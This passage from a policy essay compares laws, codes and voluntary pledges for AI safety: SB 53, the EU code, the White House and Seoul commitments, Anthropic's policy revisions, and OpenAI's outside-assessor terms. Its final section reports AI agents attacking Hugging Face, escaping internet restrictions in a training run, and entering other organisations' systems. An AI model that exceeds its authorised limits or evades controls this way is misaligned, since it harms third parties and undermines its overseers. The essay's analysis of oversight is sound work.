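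A company that does not sign the code must show the European Commission that it meets the law by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, say such companies are "expected to explain how the measures they implement ensure compliance". One suggested method is a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. The guidelines add that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

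Suppose a company that has not signed wants to rely entirely on its own staff to test a new model. Under the code, signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model. The company's gap analysis would have to identify this difference and show why its own testing is adequate. A British company that departs from Provision 9 gives a similar explanation, but to the public rather than to a regulator. Journalists and rival developers may never see the AI company's explanation, so its quality depends on the officials who read it.

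The British company also has more freedom, because it can depart from its code if it honestly explains why. The AI company must satisfy the law even if it disagrees with the code, so in that respect the arrangement resembles "apply and explain".

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
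| Who writes the safety measures? | The company | The company, in more detail | The code's drafters, or the company if it does not sign |
| May the company depart from them? | Only by changing its framework and justifying the change | Broadly as in California | Yes, if it shows that other measures meet the law |
| What is the largest penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

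For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European penalty is €600 million. A penalty of that size could affect whether the company runs a test, whereas California's might not.

### Whether companies will promise less

A company can escape liability for a promise by not making it. Suppose a public promise to run a difficult new test is worth 10 to a company in reputation, and the penalty for breaking it is 100. If the company sees a 5% chance of failing to run the test properly, the expected penalty is 5 and it makes the promise. If it sees a 20% chance, the expected penalty is 20 and it stays silent, even if it intends to try. Liability therefore most discourages promises about new and uncertain methods, which include many AI safety methods.

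Anthropic has separated its promises in a way that fits this concern. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for California and kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53's penalties began to apply, it removed the policy's pledge to pause development. Anthropic attributed the change to competition, and the timing doesn't show that the law caused it.

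The problem is more serious when companies write their own rules. An AI company in California can reduce its legal risk by promising less in its framework, because the state requires each framework to cover certain topics but doesn't set a minimum level of safety for each. A German company can't shorten the German code, so to avoid a lawsuit over a false declaration it has to disclose its departures, as the law intends. The EU code avoids much of this difficulty because a company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act.

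If liability leads a company to drop a pledge it would have broken anyway, little may be lost, and customers and governments at least learn that they can't rely on that pledge. The loss is greater when the company would probably have kept its word. A law can limit that loss by excusing honest failures, as California does for statements made in good faith, but every such exception also gives dishonest companies a defense to argue in court.

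### Harm larger than the company

Damages also deter less when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of causing harm of 5,000, and the company has assets of 1,000. The expected harm is 50, but victims can collect at most 1,000, so the company's expected loss is only 10. If a safeguard that removes the risk costs 20, society would benefit from it, but the company saves money by leaving it out.

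A larger disaster doesn't change the company's decision. If the harm is 10,000, the expected harm doubles to 100, but the company still expects to lose 10. Raising the damages a court can award makes no difference either, because the company has nothing more to pay with. If the victims have only a 50% chance of proving their case, the company's expected loss falls to 5.

The richest AI companies have enough assets to pay for most accidents in full. The limit on what a developer can pay matters for a small developer with a powerful model, and for any developer if the accident is something like an engineered pandemic. Such accidents are among the severe risks that safety frameworks exist to prevent.

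Compulsory insurance could help. If the company in the example had to insure against the full 5,000, a fair premium would be about 50, and an insurer that understood the risk would cut it to almost nothing once the company had the safeguard. Spending 20 on the safeguard would then save the company money. This works only if insurers can judge the safeguard and can pay out such large sums. Nuclear operators deal with part of the problem by sharing the cost of one another's accidents. An AI industry with a few large companies could do the same, though one bad enough accident might bankrupt them all.

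A government can also penalize a broken promise before anyone is hurt. Suppose the company has promised to use the safeguard and faces a fine of 30 for leaving it out. Because the company could easily afford the fine, the size of the possible disaster no longer affects its decision. If the chance of discovery is 80%, the expected fine is 24, so the company pays 20 for the safeguard. But if the chance is 50%, the expected fine is 15, and the company leaves the safeguard out.

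California's $1 million maximum penalty is probably too low to work this way for an expensive safeguard, unless courts count many violations. But California does try to make violations more likely to be discovered. Kodama and Chen explain that the state protects employees based there from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken its published safety policy and report it to a government agency. Those employees may be the only people outside management who know that a test never took place.

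## Whether AI commitments have held where reporting and outside checks are weak

From July 2023 until California's law took effect in January 2026, American AI companies made safety promises that hardly anyone could enforce, and they mostly did not have to report whether they kept them. Their record is the best available evidence on how voluntary commitments fare without most of the supporting conditions. It is also hard to interpret, because without reporting, outsiders often can't tell a broken promise from one kept in private.

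### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

Many of the commitments were too vague to score directly. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), for example, companies promise a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but the text doesn't specify how much is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described,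 and 0 if the researchers found no such evidence.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this commitment.

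A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, covering seven of the 30 indicators, was a promise to publish anything. A company might restrict access to its weights to 20 people, monitor them closely and disclose none of this, because a description of its defences could help a thief. It would get the same score as a company that did nothing. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they may have had little to protect.

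The scores can also be too generous. A score of 1 depends on the company's own account of what it did, and the researchers deliberately used no leaks, press reports or outside tests. The 53% is therefore the share of indicators for which a company had published supporting evidence. The share of promises that companies kept could be higher or lower.

Even a perfect count of kept promises wouldn't show that the commitments changed anything. The automated part of the search looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies signed in July, so a company could get credit for something it did before it promised to. The study also doesn't compare signatories with companies that never signed. Suppose signatories' scores had risen from 40% to 53% while those of similar companies outside the scheme rose from 30% to 43%. Both groups would have improved by 13 points, and the commitments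 would have added nothing. The high scores of Frontier Model Forum members don't show that membership made a difference either, because companies that join a safety body may have been doing more safety work anyway.

FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* also found it unclear whether the companies had acted only because of the pledge. In November 2024, after Donald Trump's election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to it. Only a handful said publicly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The companies had undertaken to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but most would not repeat this once the government that had asked for it was leaving office. This doesn't necessarily mean that they had dropped the promise.

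Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, for example six months after signing, on what they have done to meet each commitment. This would remove most of the difficulty in interpreting the paper's scores, because a company that published nothing would have broken the reporting duty itself, as a British company does if it leaves a departure from the code out of its annual report.

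### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 included a promise that is much easier to check. Companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Several of the largest companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their first frameworks in the days around the summit. They had no other obvious reason to publish at the same time, so the promise probably affected at least the timing. This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House scores. The deadline had less effect on others. xAI had only a draft by the summit and said it would publish a final version within three months. It missed that deadline too, and published the final version in August 2025.

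Twenty companies had signed the frontier AI safety commitments by December 2025, when METR counted twelve frameworks. At least eight signatories had no framework on METR's list ten months after the deadline, although another reviewer might count documents that METR left out. Nobody could penalize these companies, and they did not have to explain the delay.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow the frameworks they have published. Under the text agreed at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies assess a model's risks before deploying it. They also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a company that uses no outside evaluator can say that it didn't think one was appropriate.

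In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, and it published the model's safety information about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Both sides could be sincere, because Google had labelled the first version experimental and the dispute was partly about what counts as a release. The Seoul commitments gave no one the authority to correct a company's interpretation. Under a comply-or-explain code, Google would have had to state its interpretation at the time, and a regulator could have corrected it if it was wrong.

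*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and describes the companies' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design of the six. It assesses accountability by whether outsiders can observe what a company does, whether the company must justify itself to a competent body, and whether that body can impose consequences. Published frameworks help with the first, but the Seoul text provides nothing for the other two.

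Rost, the preprint's only author, made all the ratings himself, and he says another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline cases. He also can't separate the effect of weak institutions from the effect of very capable technology, because the arrangements for the most capable models are also the weakest. His more original point is that better reporting would reveal skipped tests, but a company could publish every test result honestly and still give a false picture of its model, because recent models can recognise when someone is testing them and change how they behave.

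### Anthropic's changing promise

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, a greater sacrifice than any other company had publicly promised.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The October 2024 revision made the requirements more flexible and came with something much like the explanations British companies give under comply-or-explain. Although nothing required it to, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of the letter of its policy in a few cases, including one set of tests that it ran three days late, and said that the lapses had posed little risk. These lapses were minor, which made them easier to admit than serious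 ones would have been.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next safety level, so that it no longer required protection against certain insiders with unusual access or skill. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. A critic could say that the company weakened the standard just before having to meet it, while a defender could say that it corrected an unrealistic standard to avoid making a claim it couldn't support. Either way, Anthropic had no departure to report, because it had changed the standard first.

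Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and went much further, removing the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Instead, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, and Risk Reports on its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

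Besides citing competitive pressure, Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. It said the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument has some merit, because if three companies are about to build the same dangerous system and one stops, the public still faces the danger from the other two.

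Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told TIME that he welcomed the emphasis on open reporting but worried about losing the fixed thresholds, because danger could then increase gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Critics can add that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. The pledge was worth making because it would hold even when a pause would hurt the business, and Anthropic removed it when a pause began to look harmful. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the company has a "significant lead", because that depends on what rivals have built in secret.

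Anthropic's published revision would do fairly well on some of the FRC's criteria for explaining a departure. The company described the background, gave a rationale and wrote clearly. It did less well on timing, because it set no date for restoring the pledge and instead made restoration depend on what other companies and governments do.

The bigger difference is that a British company has to repeat its explanation every year until it complies, whereas Anthropic explained its change once. If Anthropic develops a model in 2027 without the safeguards it once promised, it will have followed its current policy and will have no departure to explain. The revision is therefore closer to a change in the code than to a company's departure from it.

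Still, an open revision is much better than silence, because anyone can compare the versions, and the customers, employees and governments who relied on the pledge know they can no longer do so. A company could provide most of what a proper explanation would by reporting against the old version for a year or two, to show readers what difference the change made.

### The White House Accord

The Accord that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 adds an outside check that the earlier commitments lacked. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers:

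1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

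The Accord creates no new legal requirement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the President called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps the President's displeasure, which may matter if it wants government contracts or permits. The text says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

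The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will instead meet to agree on standards. Until they do, an auditor has to check whether each company's controls work as that company intended, and companies may intend very different things. Suppose one company's policy is to review every session in which its AI agents use the internet, and another's is to review one in a hundred. If both follow their policies perfectly, they could receive the same favourable report, although the second would leave 99% of those sessions unreviewed.

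The dates came later, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December. By then SpaceX represented xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report based on the White House's statement, lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
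| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord |

The wording is weakest for the board review, which companies only "will aim to" hold by the deadline. The order is also odd, because the auditor is due to be in place a month before the minimum standards. The auditor could usefully help find gaps in the standards, but if it helps design them, it will later be checking its own work.

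None of the dates is for publishing an audit report, and the Accord doesn't entitle anyone outside a company to see what its auditor found. The federal task force must write a separate report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), that report is due within 120 days of the President's announcement of 4 October, or by the start of February 2027. The public may therefore learn something from the task force soon after the boards have met.

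This leaves the board committee as the main reader. Its members have the authority to act and, unlike most shareholders, can ask to see the evidence. But at Meta and Anthropic, founders have enough votes to choose at least some of the directors, so even formally independent committee members can owe their seats to the founder whose decision they are reviewing.

### What makes an auditor independent

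Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants assessors to disclose their business ties to the company before they start, work from defined criteria and have their work reviewed by others. The gap in the Accord is real, although she runs a firm that sells such assessments and would therefore gain from rules that favoured accredited firms.

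The gap can also hurt good auditors. Suppose one firm charges $3 million for a three-month examination, and another charges $300,000 for two weeks and rarely finds anything. The Accord accepts either. A company that only wants to say it has an auditor will choose the second, and the first firm will have to cut corners or leave. This is Black's death spiral applied to audits. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) asks for rules so that firms that skimp can't undercut those that do the work properly.

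An auditor who accepts no fee still depends on the company for permission to enter the building, look at the models and speak to the staff, and may hope to be invited back.

OpenAI has provided the most detailed example so far. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for assessors, including that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the Accord.

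Transluce, a non-profit research group, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, published some of its terms, which appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
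|---|---|---|
| What does it examine? | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | How good OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour are |
| How long does it have? | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Who decides what it sees? | OpenAI can withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
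| Who chooses the staff it talks to? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Can OpenAI ask for cuts to the report? | Yes, for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What can't it publish? | What employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

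The rule on employees' statements could keep important information from readers. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can look for proof in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If Apollo finds no proof and OpenAI declines, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not that it was a report of a monitoring system being switched off.

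The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious limit, because a model can do harm before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests. If Transluce finds a similar danger in an unreleased model, it can't publish the finding. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority should see them.

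METR's assessment covers misbehaviour in a single training run, the largest of its kind OpenAI has done. METR had proposed a broader survey in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Most accountants would hesitate to call a firm an independent auditor of a client that had recently tried to buy it, even if the firm's research was excellent.

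These terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access he had promised. The best evidence comes from Transluce, an assessor with good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. It wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the pilot a retreat. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them over inappropriate sharing of information during outside work on safety. They have a grievance, so their view of OpenAI's motives should be treated with some caution, but the written terms support their main complaint. Their firing may also make current employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

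OpenAI can reasonably say that it has to protect trade secrets and its models' weights, and that nobody has done this before. Both Transluce and OpenAI describe the pilot as a first step, with a longer assessment and broader access to follow in early 2027. Critics at Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, largely reject that argument. But even with six weeks and partial access, an outside group will learn more than the public has ever been able to.

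One of Transluce's terms also works partly like a comply-or-explain code. Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI doesn't have to give reasons, but an outsider will record the departures from full access. That record is more reliable than OpenAI's own list would be, and harder for the company to leave out.

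An auditor also needs enough time and skill to use the access it gets. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another group spent six days investigating on site at OpenAI. By METR's count, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so each person would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day to cover them all. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to METR's report. The investigation still uncovered important facts about the attack, but it was not an audit in the financial sense.

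Finally, readers of a report have to trust whoever wrote it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. These critics fear that the evaluators will exaggerate the danger, while others fear that evaluators who depend on AI companies for access will play it down. No evaluator can satisfy everyone, so it is more important that evaluators publish their methods, which lets readers check the reasoning without having to trust the author.

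### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did hold back in 2026, at some cost to themselves, and no regulator is known to have ordered it.

- In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).
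- Later that month, after the Hugging Face attack, it said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Axios reported this in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
- Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.
- On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models use tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
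- OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own.

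These events count against the bleakest prediction about voluntary commitments, that competition will make a company drop every safety measure as soon as it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI gave up some training time and a product launch, and Anthropic gave up several weeks of some higher-risk training. The August pause on Astra is also some evidence that safety frameworks matter, because the company linked it to a risk level it had defined in advance.

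But a developer that had never signed a commitment might have paused too, for legal and commercial reasons. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and possibly to criminal investigation. It is also a poor product, since a bank won't want an agent that ignores the limits on its task.

Public exposure also put pressure on OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. The 20 September incident is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because it began inside OpenAI's training run and the company reported it. But the Associated Press linked the pause that followed to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

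Regulators were also already paying attention. According to Axios, the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and a Senate inquiry followed in September. If companies expected officials to examine their records, the pauses fit Short and Toffel's finding that close monitoring makes self-regulation more reliable. ITPro writes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced its decision on outside assessments, but in the sentence it quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments support the Accord.

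The cost of the pauses is also uncertain. Two weeks is less than 4% of a year, and the August pause covered only one kind of training. Cancelling a launch is more expensive, but a company with another strong model on sale can afford it more easily than one without.

These explanations are hard to separate because they all applied at once and to only a few companies. The type of harm is one clue. The pauses mostly followed cases in which agents broke into, or tried to reach, systems they were not supposed to touch. These cases have an identifiable victim who can complain, sue or go to the press. If the promises themselves caused the pauses, companies should also pause over dangers with no such victim, such as a model that could help a stranger make a weapon. The Astra pause comes closest, since OpenAI acted on what the model might be able to do. But that was also a cyber risk, and it came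 to light less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face.

The disclosures may be incomplete too. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI around the time it announced its assessors, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested the claim yet, and some of the 80 incidents may be minor or already public. If the claim is roughly right, most of the incidents did not lead to a publicly known pause.

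Outsiders can also rely only on the companies' own statements about when each pause started, what it covered and when it ended. An assessor inside the company could check these details against the training records in a few days. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments will examine whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.
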